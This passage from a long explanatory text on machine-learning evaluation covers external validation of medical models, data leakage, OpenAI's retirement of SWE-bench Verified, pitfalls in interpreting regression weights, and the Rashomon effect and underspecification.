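Such a drop can have causes other than a flaw in the training data. For instance, the published figures may show more severe disease than ordinary hospital images, which would make the task different. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, as it did with simpler models. Differences in labelling can also raise the score on outside images. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* reports an AUC 5% to 11% higher on outside images, which the researchers attribute to human readers agreeing on a larger share of them.

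A test at another site does not reveal a network's reliance on cues that also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. If either correlates with COVID-19 in both places, a network can use it and still pass the test. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

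Careful collection can prevent some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether image sharpness or contrast alone could predict the label in four COVID-19 datasets. They predicted it in COVIDx, a popular public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in the other three, which medical professionals had assembled.

### What external tests of medical models found in 2025 and 2026

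Most medical models lose some accuracy at a new site, but the size of the loss varies widely. All six models in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, did somewhat worse on outside data. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) found a median drop in accuracy of 6.4 percentage points. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, the AUC fell by 0.12 on average, and the models that did worse included one designed to be interpretable.

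Other models lost no accuracy. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a review from September 2026, lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at an outside hospital, and a voice model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78. Speech recordings vary with language and microphone, which may explain why several of the large drops involve voices.

The commercial clot detector shows how hard it can be to interpret a change in accuracy. Its sensitivity was 94.9% in the tests behind its US approval, but Mansuri and colleagues measured 86.8% at 17 facilities. The sensitivity of a companion product, which looks for clots in scans taken for other reasons, fell from 89.7% to 73.5%. Both systems also raised fewer false alarms than in the approval tests, so a stricter alarm threshold could explain part of the drop in sensitivity. The researchers also could not confirm that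 the hospitals ran the approved version.

A language model extracted the reference answers from radiologists' reports, so a clot that the system found but the radiologist missed counted as a false alarm. The main test also left out about a quarter of the scans because their quality was poor or the report was inconclusive.

Many models are never tested this way. Only 35% of the fetal ultrasound studies used data from an outside centre. Of the 169 studies that *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (October 2026) reviewed, 21 had external validation and 136 had no clearly independent test of any kind. None of the 169 tested its model separately on a later period, although data change as much over time as they do between places. Gourabathina and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where new variants, vaccination and treatments kept changing which groups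 of patients mattered. *From bedside to bench* argues that no tool is ever "fully validated" and that hospitals have to repeat the tests as patients and care change.

### Cases in which the cue and the core feature disagree

The most demanding test uses cases in which the cue points to one answer and the core feature to the other. The auditor has to know both, and has to find or make cases that rarely occur naturally, such as waterbirds on land. In medicine, a model for diagnosing collapsed lungs may have learned to detect the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. A suitable test set would contain collapsed lungs before a drain is inserted and re-expanded lungs with the drain still in place. A model that relies only on the drain would get every one of these wrong.

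The score on such cases helps to predict accuracy in other settings:

accuracy = (share of cases that agree × accuracy on them) + (share that disagree × accuracy on them)

If a model scores 98% where the cue and the core feature agree and 40% where they disagree, its overall accuracy is 95.1% when they disagree in 5% of cases and 69% when they disagree in 50%. This assumes that the two settings differ only in how often the cue and the core feature disagree.

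The test measures reliance on only one cue. Constructed images can also look odd in ways that cause errors unrelated to that cue, so the auditor needs control images that are made by the same process but have the cue and the core feature in agreement. The auditor also has to test the exact model that will be deployed, since models that differ only in random seed can perform equally well on held-out data but differently on this test.

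### Leakage between training and test data

So far, the test cases have been new to the model. Sometimes they aren't, and then the held-out score is too high even for the original source. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between the features and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They distinguish eight types:

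- Four come from failing to keep training and test data apart: having no test set, preparing both sets together, choosing features with the help of the test data, and having duplicates in both.
- One is a feature that the model should not have, such as the use of blood pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure.
- In the other three, the test cases do not represent the cases in the scientific claim. They may come from an earlier period than the training data, from the same patients, or from an unrepresentative sample.

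Choosing features on the full dataset can inflate test accuracy. In a dataset of 100 cases with evenly split yes-or-no labels and 1,000 features that are all coin flips, the feature that best matches the labels will agree with them in about 66 cases by luck. If the researcher picks that feature before setting test cases aside, it will seem to predict their labels too.

Balancing groups can cause leakage too. Suppose a researcher makes 19 copies of each exception to a shortcut and then splits the data at random, with 80% for training. Almost every exception in the test set then has an identical copy in the training set, so the score on exceptions measures how well the model memorized them.

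In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields at its last update in May 2024. The list draws on whatever reviews other researchers have carried out, so it can't be used to estimate the overall rate of leakage. AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that the total is a vast underestimate, because in many fields where someone looked systematically, most of the sampled studies had leakage.

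Leakage can change a scientific conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four papers that claimed complex models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression. One had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and another had used stand-ins for the outcome as features. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better in any of the four.

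Testing on fresh cases from the same source exposes duplicates and badly chosen features, because the model wasn't trained on those cases, but it doesn't expose a forbidden feature that is also present in the fresh records. To find such a feature, the auditor has to check when each feature became known and whether it would be available at prediction time.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

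SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects, had both wrong answers and leakage. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. Three engineers had checked each task before OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and AI companies then used it widely to report progress.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI had re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name missing from the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests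 checked for features that the description did not request.

That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that repaired every fault but could not guess the unstated requirements might score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement.

A model can pass a faulty task if it has seen the original solution, which is possible because the projects are public. OpenAI used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and for some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of these included a parameter that the task description doesn't require but that a later release of the software introduced.

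As with the clerks' errors, a model that had learned the flaw could outscore one that did the task properly. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of leakage. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

### Shortcuts that hold wherever the model is used

A shortcut may not need fixing if the cue predicts the outcome everywhere the model will be used, because removing it would lower accuracy. The insurer who forecasts pneumonia deaths under current care is right to keep the negative asthma weight. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly allow test cases to depend on training cases, which would otherwise count as leakage, if the scientific claim is about data with the same dependence. For example, a model that predicts next month's readings for patients in its training data may be tested on those patients.

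The reply holds if the cue is present when someone needs the prediction and if acting on the prediction doesn't change the relationship. Chest drains fail the first condition. They accompany collapsed lungs at every hospital, so a model that detects them may pass every external test. Zech and colleagues point out that such a model could still miss patients who arrive at an emergency department with a collapsed lung and no drain yet. The asthma rule fails the second condition because the hospital would use it to withdraw the care that made it true.

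*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious version. Doctors order tests when they suspect that a patient is deteriorating, and a model can predict the deterioration from those orders. The orders are genuine information, available when the model makes its prediction, and doctors at other hospitals have similar habits. But the model's warning is of little use to doctors who already suspect that the patient is deteriorating.

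Researchers can check for this by scoring the model only on predictions made before the doctors reacted. Yang and colleagues report the results of this check for two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system. An early version had an AUC of 0.62 on all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Excluding predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment lowered the AUC to 0.47, no better than guessing. For an updated version, the AUC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 when researchers excluded predictions made after the first relevant order, such as one for antibiotics or a blood culture. The two studies used different cut-offs, and excluding later predictions also changes the mix of patients, so the drops do not measure exactly how much either version relied on the doctors' actions.

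## Reading the weights of a linear model

A test on outside data can show that a model fails, but not which learned relationship caused the failure. Finding that out requires looking inside the model, which is easiest with a linear model because it has one weight per feature. But the weights can mislead even when the labels are correct, the cases are a fair sample and no important feature is missing.

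### Two features that are almost the same

Suppose an outcome depends on two features, A and B, each with a true weight of 0.5. Both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation, r, is 0.99. Statisticians call such strong correlation among a model's features multicollinearity. To see what it does to the estimated weights, a and b, it helps to replace the features with two combinations of them:

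S = (A + B) / √2, with variance 1 + r = 1.99

D = (A − B) / √2, with variance 1 − r = 0.01

S and D are uncorrelated, and the model makes the same predictions in either form:

a × A + b × B = [(a + b) / √2] × S + [(a − b) / √2] × D

When features are uncorrelated, linear regression estimates each weight separately. The estimate varies from one dataset to the next, with this variance:

variance of a weight = residual variance / (number of cases × variance of the feature)

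The residual variance is the part of the outcome's variance that the features don't explain. For S and D, the formula gives:

variance of (a + b) = 2 × residual variance / (number of cases × 1.99)

variance of (a − b) = 2 × residual variance / (number of cases × 0.01)

The variance of the difference between the two weights is 199 times that of their sum, so its standard error is 14 times as large. With 1,000 cases and a residual variance of 1, the standard error is 0.03 for the sum and 0.45 for the difference. One dataset might therefore give weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another 0.3 and 0.7.

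This would not show up in the held-out score. A model with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average squared error of 1.0018, compared with 1 for the correct model, because A and B are nearly equal in almost every case. For the same reason, the data contain little information about how to divide the weight between them.

The argument extends to any number of features. The eigenvectors of their correlation matrix, the table of correlations between every pair, define uncorrelated combinations of the features, and each eigenvalue is the variance of its combination. The weights vary more along combinations with smaller eigenvalues, and the variance of the weights grows without limit as the eigenvalue approaches zero.

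For a single feature, the usual measure of the problem is the variance inflation factor, or VIF:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the feature's variance that the other features explain. For A it is 0.99², or 0.98, and the VIF is 50. Estimating A's weight to a given precision therefore takes 50 times as many cases as it would if A and B were unrelated. By a common rule of thumb, a VIF above 10 indicates severe collinearity.

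### Superconductors and glass

Real datasets can be far worse than this. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, studied two from physics. One lists 21,263 superconductors and the temperature below which each conducts electricity without resistance. It has 81 features. One is the number of elements in the material, and the other 80 are ten summaries, such as the mean and the range, for each of eight properties of those elements. The other dataset covers 40,000 particles from a simulated liquid that forms glass. The task is to use six properties of each particle's surroundings, each averaged over ten distances, to predict how far the particle will move.

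The researchers first trained on ten cases per feature, which they consider a realistic amount, and repeated the fit on 500 resampled datasets. The standard deviations of the weights were often at least as large as the weights themselves. In the superconductor data, the largest eigenvalue is about 635,000 times the smallest. The weighted mean of the atomic radius had one of the largest weights in the model, but its VIF was around 10,000, so the other features could almost entirely replace it.

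With 200 cases per feature, the weights became much more stable. The models explained 73.5% of the variance in the superconductor test data and 73.9% in the glass test data, almost the same as in training, so they were not overfitting. But the weights of similar features still alternated between positive and negative. For example, the mean atomic mass and the geometric mean of the atomic mass are strongly correlated, and both correlate with the outcome in the same direction, yet their weights had opposite signs.

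Two features are enough to show how this happens. Suppose A and B again have a correlation of 0.99, A has a correlation of 0.60 with the outcome, and B has one of 0.58. If the outcome also has a standard deviation of 1, the regression weights are:

(0.60 + 0.58) / (2 × 1.99) ± (0.60 − 0.58) / (2 × 0.01) = 0.30 ± 1.00

A gets 1.30 and B gets −0.70. The two correlations differ by only 0.02, but the formula divides that gap by 0.02. If these are the true correlations, more data will not change the weights, which correctly describe a pattern in which the outcome rises with A minus B. High values of B still tend to go with high outcomes, since B and the outcome have a strong positive correlation. The negative weight reflects how the outcome differs between cases with the same A and different B, and B varies little among such cases, with a standard deviation of only 0.14 once A is known.

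### What ridge regression repairs

Ridge regression is a common remedy. It adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, and a number called α sets the strength of the penalty. In the formula for the weights, ridge regression adds α to every eigenvalue. An α of 0.1 hardly affects a division by 1.99, but it turns a division by 0.01 into a division by 0.11. In the example, this has the following effect:

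| α | Weight on A | Weight on B | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | −0.70 | 37.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | −0.21 | 36.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 35.3% |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 31.1% |

Sharma and colleagues found similar results in their data. With α at 0.1 and only ten cases per feature, the weights varied far less between datasets, most of the alternation disappeared, and the signs tended to match each feature's own correlation with the outcome. They also proved that the ridge version of the VIF cannot exceed 1/(4α), which is 2.5 when α is 0.1. In most of the datasets they tried, including those on wine quality and household energy use, the largest VIF was close to this limit over a wide range of α.

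Analysts usually choose the α that gives the best score on held-out data, but this doesn't necessarily give the weights that best reflect the real relationships. In both physics datasets, the test score hardly changed until α reached about 0.1. Within such a range, the weights can change drastically, because the combinations of features with small eigenvalues contribute little to the predictions. In the table, B's weight changes sign between α = 0.01 and α = 0.1, while the explained variance falls by about one percentage point. Sharma and colleagues conclude that there is no fundamental reason to prefer any one value of α for interpretation.

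Stable weights can also be wrong. Suppose A has a true weight of 1 and B has no influence at all, with the same correlation of 0.99 between them. Ridge regression with α at 0.1 gives A a weight of 0.52 and B a weight of 0.43, however many cases there are. The penalty is lower when two similar features share the weight, so ridge regression divides it almost equally. Ordinary regression would give the right weights on average, but they would vary much more from one dataset to the next.

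The researchers suggest using fewer features, such as by removing those with a very large VIF, and leave the choice of method to future work. Removing features makes the remaining weights more stable, but it does not show which features matter. If an analyst dropped A and kept B, B would get a weight of 0.99. The analyst could safely conclude only that A, B or something closely related to both predicts the outcome.

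### A feature that helps without being related to the outcome

A weight can also mislead when it is stable and exactly right. Suppose Y is the outcome and X₂ is a quantity that has nothing to do with it, both with a variance of 1. The dataset contains X₂ and a second measurement, X₁ = Y − X₂. Rearranging this gives the perfect model:

Y = 1 × X₁ + 1 × X₂

Both features have a weight of 1, but X₂ is independent of Y and predicts nothing on its own. X₁ alone explains half of the variance in Y. Adding X₂ removes the part of X₁ that is unrelated to Y, so the two together explain all of the variance. A feature that is unrelated to the outcome but improves prediction in this way is called a suppressor variable.

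Medical data can easily contain such features. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. With numbers invented for illustration, suppose the marker rises by 2 units for each unit of severity and is 6 units higher in men. The perfect model is then:

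severity = 0.5 × (marker) − 3 × (male) + constant

The weight of −3 only corrects for the marker's higher normal level in men. A doctor who read it as a fact about the disease would wrongly conclude that men get it less severely. A weight on age can similarly correct for blood pressure, which tends to change with age even in people without the disease.

The weights alone are not enough to tell a suppressor from an informative feature. If X₁ and X₂ were independent, weights of 1 and 1 would mean that each has its own information about the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that nobody can interpret even a simple model without knowing how its features are related. Generalized additive models like the one for pneumonia have the same problem, as do many methods for scoring the importance of features.

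### Forward and backward models

Brain researchers ran into this problem because they often train a linear model to recognise what a person is doing from many measurement channels, then treat the channels with large weights as the place where the activity happens. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place. They distinguish two kinds of model. A backward model computes the outcome from the features, as regressions and classifiers do. A forward model describes each feature as a multiple of the outcome plus noise. For the example with X₁ and X₂, the forward model is:

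X₁ = 1 × Y + noise

X₂ = 0 × Y + noise

The multipliers, here 1 and 0, are the activation pattern. They show how strongly the outcome is present in each feature, which is what people usually want to learn from the weights. Haufe and colleagues proved that every linear backward model has exactly one corresponding forward model, if the noise in the forward model is uncorrelated with the backward model's output. For a model with a single output, its pattern is:

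pattern = (covariance matrix of the features × weights) / variance of the output

In the example, X₁ has a variance of 2, X₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is −1. The output is Y itself, so its variance is 1. The pattern is then:

X₁: 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1

X₂: (−1) × 1 + 1 × 1 = 0

The weights were (1, 1), but the pattern is (1, 0), which is correct. The calculation works because multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights gives the covariance of each feature with the model's output. A suppressor helps the model compute its output but doesn't vary with it, so its entry in the pattern is 0.

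A less obvious example in the 2013 paper has two channels and two experimental conditions. The first channel's average signal is 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while the second channel's is zero in both. Within each condition, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The correlation with the condition was 0.83 for the first channel and 0.04 for the second. The best linear classifier reached a correlation of 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first.

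Over both conditions together, the first channel's variance is 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27. Multiplying the covariance matrix by weights of 1 and 2 gives:

first channel: 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67

second channel: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The channel with the larger weight again has a pattern value of zero.

Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels to test how well patterns recover the truth in a harder case. A signal that depended on the condition made up 10% of the data, a distracting signal made up 60%, and noise made up the rest. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression correlated at 0.44 with the true pattern of the signal. Penalties on large weights raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.76. After the weights were transformed into patterns, it was between 0.96 and 0.99. Every set of weights had large values in a corner of the grid where only the distracting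 signal was present, and these values were so consistent across datasets that a significance test would have found them significant.

The results were similar for real recordings. The researchers separated five rhythms from the electrical activity on the scalp of a resting person. For each rhythm, they found the single brain source that best reproduced the pattern and the one that best reproduced the weights. The fit was almost perfect for the patterns, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but poor for the weights, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.56.

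### Where the transformation fails

If a model's output is mostly noise, the transformation shows which features covary with that noise, so Haufe and colleagues recommend checking the model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. The calculation also needs enough cases to estimate the covariances, and in this form it applies only to linear models. According to Haufe and colleagues in 2026, the newer PatternGAM and PatternLocal extend the idea to non-linear models.

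For ordinary linear regression, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the outcome. This covariance can be calculated without fitting a model, and in the simulation it recovered the signal as well as the patterns did. The pattern is therefore easy to interpret, but it doesn't separate the influence of one feature from that of another, which is the purpose of a regression. A feature with no influence of its own will have a non-zero pattern value if it correlates with one that does. A shortcut will also have a non-zero value, because it predicts the label in the dataset. The transformation can expose a suppressor, but it cannot distinguish a shortcut from a core feature.

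A pattern value of zero doesn't always mean that a feature is irrelevant, either. In the earlier drug example, if patients were a third of a unit sicker for every extra unit of dose, instead of half a unit, the gain of 1 point from the drug and the loss of 3 × 1/3 points from the illness would cancel, and dose would have no correlation with health. A regression on dose and severity would correctly give dose a weight of 1, but dose's pattern value would be 0. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* points out the same structure in a classic example where half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients died. The treatment's weight is zero until the regression includes the patients' sex.

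Dose in this example and sex in the marker example therefore look the same statistically, since neither correlates with the outcome and both have a large weight. But the weight on dose is a causal effect, while the weight on sex is a correction for a measurement. We can only tell them apart by knowing about the drug and the marker.

### How often false weights are large

Haufe and colleagues showed that weights can be arbitrarily misleading, but not how often this happens. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, replied that the published examples were special cases with weak signals. They took usable recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of a resting patient with epilepsy and divided them at random into two imaginary conditions. They added an artificial signal to some of the electrodes in one condition, so the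 noise was real but the location of the signal was known. They varied the signal's strength and the number of electrodes that carried it, and trained two kinds of linear classifier.

Both classifiers gave weight to some electrodes without a signal, mainly when the signal was weak, and these errors disappeared when it was strong. In most settings, an electrode without a signal was unlikely to be among the ten with the largest weights, which researchers tend to report. Testing each electrode separately produced some false findings when the signal was strong.

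This is good evidence that large weights are often in the right place, at least in recordings like these. But it comes from one patient, and Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did not vary the noise correlation between electrodes, which creates suppressors. They also acknowledge that it is hard to know whether a given dataset has a strong enough signal. Calculating the pattern takes one line of code, so there is little reason to rely on the weights alone.

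### Reading every coefficient as a cause

Medical papers often list the weights of a regression, called coefficients, in a table, as though each were the effect of its feature on the outcome. In *OpenSAFELY*, Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020) analysed the records of 17,278,392 adults in England, of whom 10,926 had died with COVID-19. Their regression gave current smokers a hazard ratio of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.97), which means that smokers' death rate at any given time was 11% lower, other features being equal. Read as an effect, this would suggest that smoking protected people from dying of COVID-19.

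The regression also included chronic lung disease, which smoking causes. It therefore compared smokers with non-smokers who had the same lung disease status, and left out any harm that smoking does by causing the disease. When Williamson and colleagues adjusted only for age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity, the hazard ratio for current smoking was 1.07, with an interval of 0.98 to 1.18. They said that 0.89 was not a causal effect.

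Leaving out the harm through lung disease could explain a hazard ratio close to 1, but not one below 1. Van Cauwenberg, De Paepe and Poppe (2023), in *Lost without a cause*, suggest a further bias. Air pollution, for example, may cause both lung disease and deaths from COVID-19. Among people with lung disease, those who don't smoke are more likely to have got it from pollution, which also makes them more likely to die. Including lung disease in the model opens this path because two arrows point into it, one from smoking and one from pollution. Van Cauwenberg and colleagues say that some readers took the smoking result as causal anyway, and that it led to policies, which they do not name.

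Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named this mistake after the table in which medical papers usually print their coefficients. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke. Age and smoking may affect both, so the researchers include them in the regression. Suppose the causes are as follows:

- Age influences smoking, HIV and strokes.
- Smoking influences HIV and strokes.
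- HIV influences strokes.

The coefficient for HIV then measures its total effect on stroke risk. The coefficient for smoking measures only a direct effect, which excludes any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely. The coefficient for age excludes any effect that age has through smoking or HIV. All three coefficients are correct, but they don't all measure the same kind of effect.

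Suppose something unrecorded influences both smoking and strokes. The HIV coefficient is still correct, because adjusting for smoking blocks the path from the unrecorded cause to HIV. But the smoking coefficient now has omitted-variable bias. The age coefficient is wrong too, because age and the unrecorded cause both influence smoking, and adjusting for smoking creates an association between them. A regression can therefore estimate one effect correctly while the coefficients of all its other features are wrong.

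The size of the error varies by feature. *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy* (2018) measured it in 2,963,888 California births, using a regression designed to estimate how preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, affects the risk of premature birth. It then fitted a suitable regression for each of three other features. The estimate for an earlier premature birth rose by 10%, and the estimate for the mother's education hardly changed. The estimate for alcohol abuse fell by 23% after adjusting for drug abuse, which the original regression had left out.

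Researchers seldom state the assumptions that would justify reading coefficients as causal effects. Reinhammar and Waernbaum (2025), in *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, reviewed 66 studies of risk factors in leading medical journals and their sister publications. Of these, 58 aimed to explain an outcome rather than predict it, but only three included a diagram of the assumed causes. Thirteen used stepwise selection, which adds or removes features according to how well they fit the data. It is not designed to find the features a study needs to adjust for.

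Reinhammar and Waernbaum also warn against comparing the weights of logistic regressions that contain different features. Suppose an exposure raises the risk of a disease from 10% to 25% in one half of the population and from 75% to 90% in the other half. The exposure triples the odds in both halves, so a logistic regression that includes which half a person belongs to gives it a weight of ln 3, or 1.10. In the population as a whole, the risk rises from 42.5% to 57.5%, and a regression without that feature gives a weight of 0.60. The weights differ even if the exposure is equally common in both halves and the feature is therefore not a confounder. Both weights are correct, but the first describes the exposure's effect within each half and the second describes its effect in the whole population.

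Experts disagree about whether to report the other coefficients. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, says they are not worth reporting. Westreich and Greenland would allow them if the authors say which kind of effect each one measures, or fit a separate regression for each feature.

### A checklist for reading a coefficient

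1. Write down the units. In the pneumonia example, the age weight of 0.4 per decade is the same as 0.04 per year. To compare the sizes of weights, multiply each by the standard deviation of its feature.
2. Refit the model on several hundred datasets drawn at random, with replacement, from the original cases. If the weight often changes sign, do not interpret it.
3. Calculate the VIF. If it is above 10, find the features that overlap with this one and interpret their combined weight, which is usually much more stable than the separate weights.
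4. If the model uses a penalty such as ridge, refit it with every penalty that gives about the same test score. Keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them.
5. Calculate the covariance between the feature and the model's output. If it is close to zero and the weight is large, refit the model without each of the other features in turn. When the weight disappears along with another feature, ask someone who knows the subject whether the first feature corrects a measurement, like sex in the marker example, or has an effect that something else hides, like the drug dose.
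6. List everything else in the model and mark whatever the feature itself could cause. The coefficient leaves out any effect that passes through the marked features. To estimate the total effect, remove them and refit.
7. Check whether the other features were chosen for this one. *Reflection on modern methods* notes that estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model.
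8. Look for differences between groups that a single weight would average out. In the COVID-19 study, the fully adjusted hazard ratio for high blood pressure was 0.89, which suggests slight protection. When Williamson and colleagues let it vary with age, it was 3.10 for people under 40 and 0.73 for those over 80.

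## Comparing models that are equally accurate

When two features are nearly the same, a linear model can divide the weight between them in many ways without losing accuracy. Larger models can fit the same data equally well in far more ways. The weights of any one model are therefore partly an accident of training, and training many models and comparing them shows how large that accidental part is.

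### The Rashomon effect

*Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) named this problem the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses describe the same crime differently. Its example is a linear regression that uses five of 30 available variables. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. The paper prints three such equations, which together use 14 variables. Only one variable appears in more than one equation, and its weight is −0.6 in the first and −13.2 in the third.

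Other kinds of model behaved the same way. Breiman could get a quite different decision tree, with almost the same test error, by removing a random 2% to 3% of the training cases. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three features, starting from new random weights each time, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Breiman regarded predictive accuracy as the measure of how well a model reproduces nature, but these models were too similar in accuracy to choose between them on that basis.

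### Ten parts of one housing survey

Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning: An Applied Econometric Approach*, showed this effect in real data. They predicted house values in the 2011 American Housing Survey from 150 variables, using LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. In one fit, for example, LASSO left out the number of dining rooms. But the variables it keeps are not necessarily the ones that matter.

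They then divided the homes at random into ten parts of about 5,000 and trained a separate model on each. All ten explained about the same share of the variance, and each left out more than half of the variables. But a variable that one model used was often missing from another, and there were few stable patterns.

For example, suppose two predictors, A and B, have a correlation of 0.98 with each other and predict the outcome equally well. In a sample of 100 cases, their correlations with the outcome might be 0.61 for A and 0.59 for B. With a penalty of 0.1, LASSO gives A a weight of 0.61 − 0.1 = 0.51. B could then add only 0.59 − 0.98 × 0.51 = 0.09, which is less than the penalty, so B gets a weight of exactly zero. In the next sample, the two correlations might be reversed, and LASSO would keep B and drop A.

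LASSO reliably finds the right variables only if few variables matter and the irrelevant ones are almost unrelated to them. Mullainathan and Spiess consider this unrealistic for houses, because those with more rooms tend to have more floor area. With ordinary regression, the reader would at least see large standard errors as a warning, but LASSO does not normally provide standard errors.

### Underspecification

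*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out performance from the same data. These models may give similar answers on the standard test but very different ones on other data. D'Amour (2021) linked this work to Breiman's Rashomon effect.

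One of their examples is a standard model of epidemics. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate of β per day and stay infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at this daily rate:

growth rate = β − 1/D

If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the growth rate is 0.2. If β is 0.7 and D is 2, it is also 0.2, so the two versions fit the early weeks equally well. The share of the population infected at the peak, however, is:

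peak share = 1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD)

This is 30% for the first version and 4.5% for the second. In the researchers' own simulation, the peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and the forecast depended on the initial value of D in training. More counts from the early weeks would hardly help, so epidemiologists have to determine D from outside evidence, such as studies of how the virus develops in patients.

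To see whether large networks have the same problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. The researchers then tested all 50 on strongly distorted images and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings.

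| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

On pixelated images, the copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much as on the standard test, and a copy's standard score hardly predicted how well it did on distorted images. Scores varied little on ObjectNet, but two copies still disagreed on 51% of its images, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

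Equally accurate models can also differ in how much they rely on a particular shortcut. The researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. They had each version compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. Across professions, the gap between the two ratings correlated with the actual share of women in the profession at 0.3 in some versions and 0.7 in others. All 100 versions were about equally accurate, with ratings that correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90.

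Fifteen networks predicted acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients, with similar scores on the standard test. The researchers then shifted the time of day of every entry and removed the blood tests that are irrelevant to the diagnosis. The networks' performance fell by different amounts. Between two networks that differed only in their random seed, most of the decisions that flipped were not the same. A network trained without the time of day did just as well on the standard test, so scoring well on it did not require that information.

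This problem also affects linear models. In one study, researchers built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes, each with a different choice among nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The models performed similarly on British people but varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

When the procedure is underspecified, the copies differ, and one without the flaw may score just as well. But in the earlier case of a cue that raises held-out accuracy, every copy should learn the same flaw, and correcting it lowers the score.

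### How much a good model can rely on a feature

Retraining finds only some of the good models. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed calculating the most and the least that any good model could rely on a feature. Their method has three parts:

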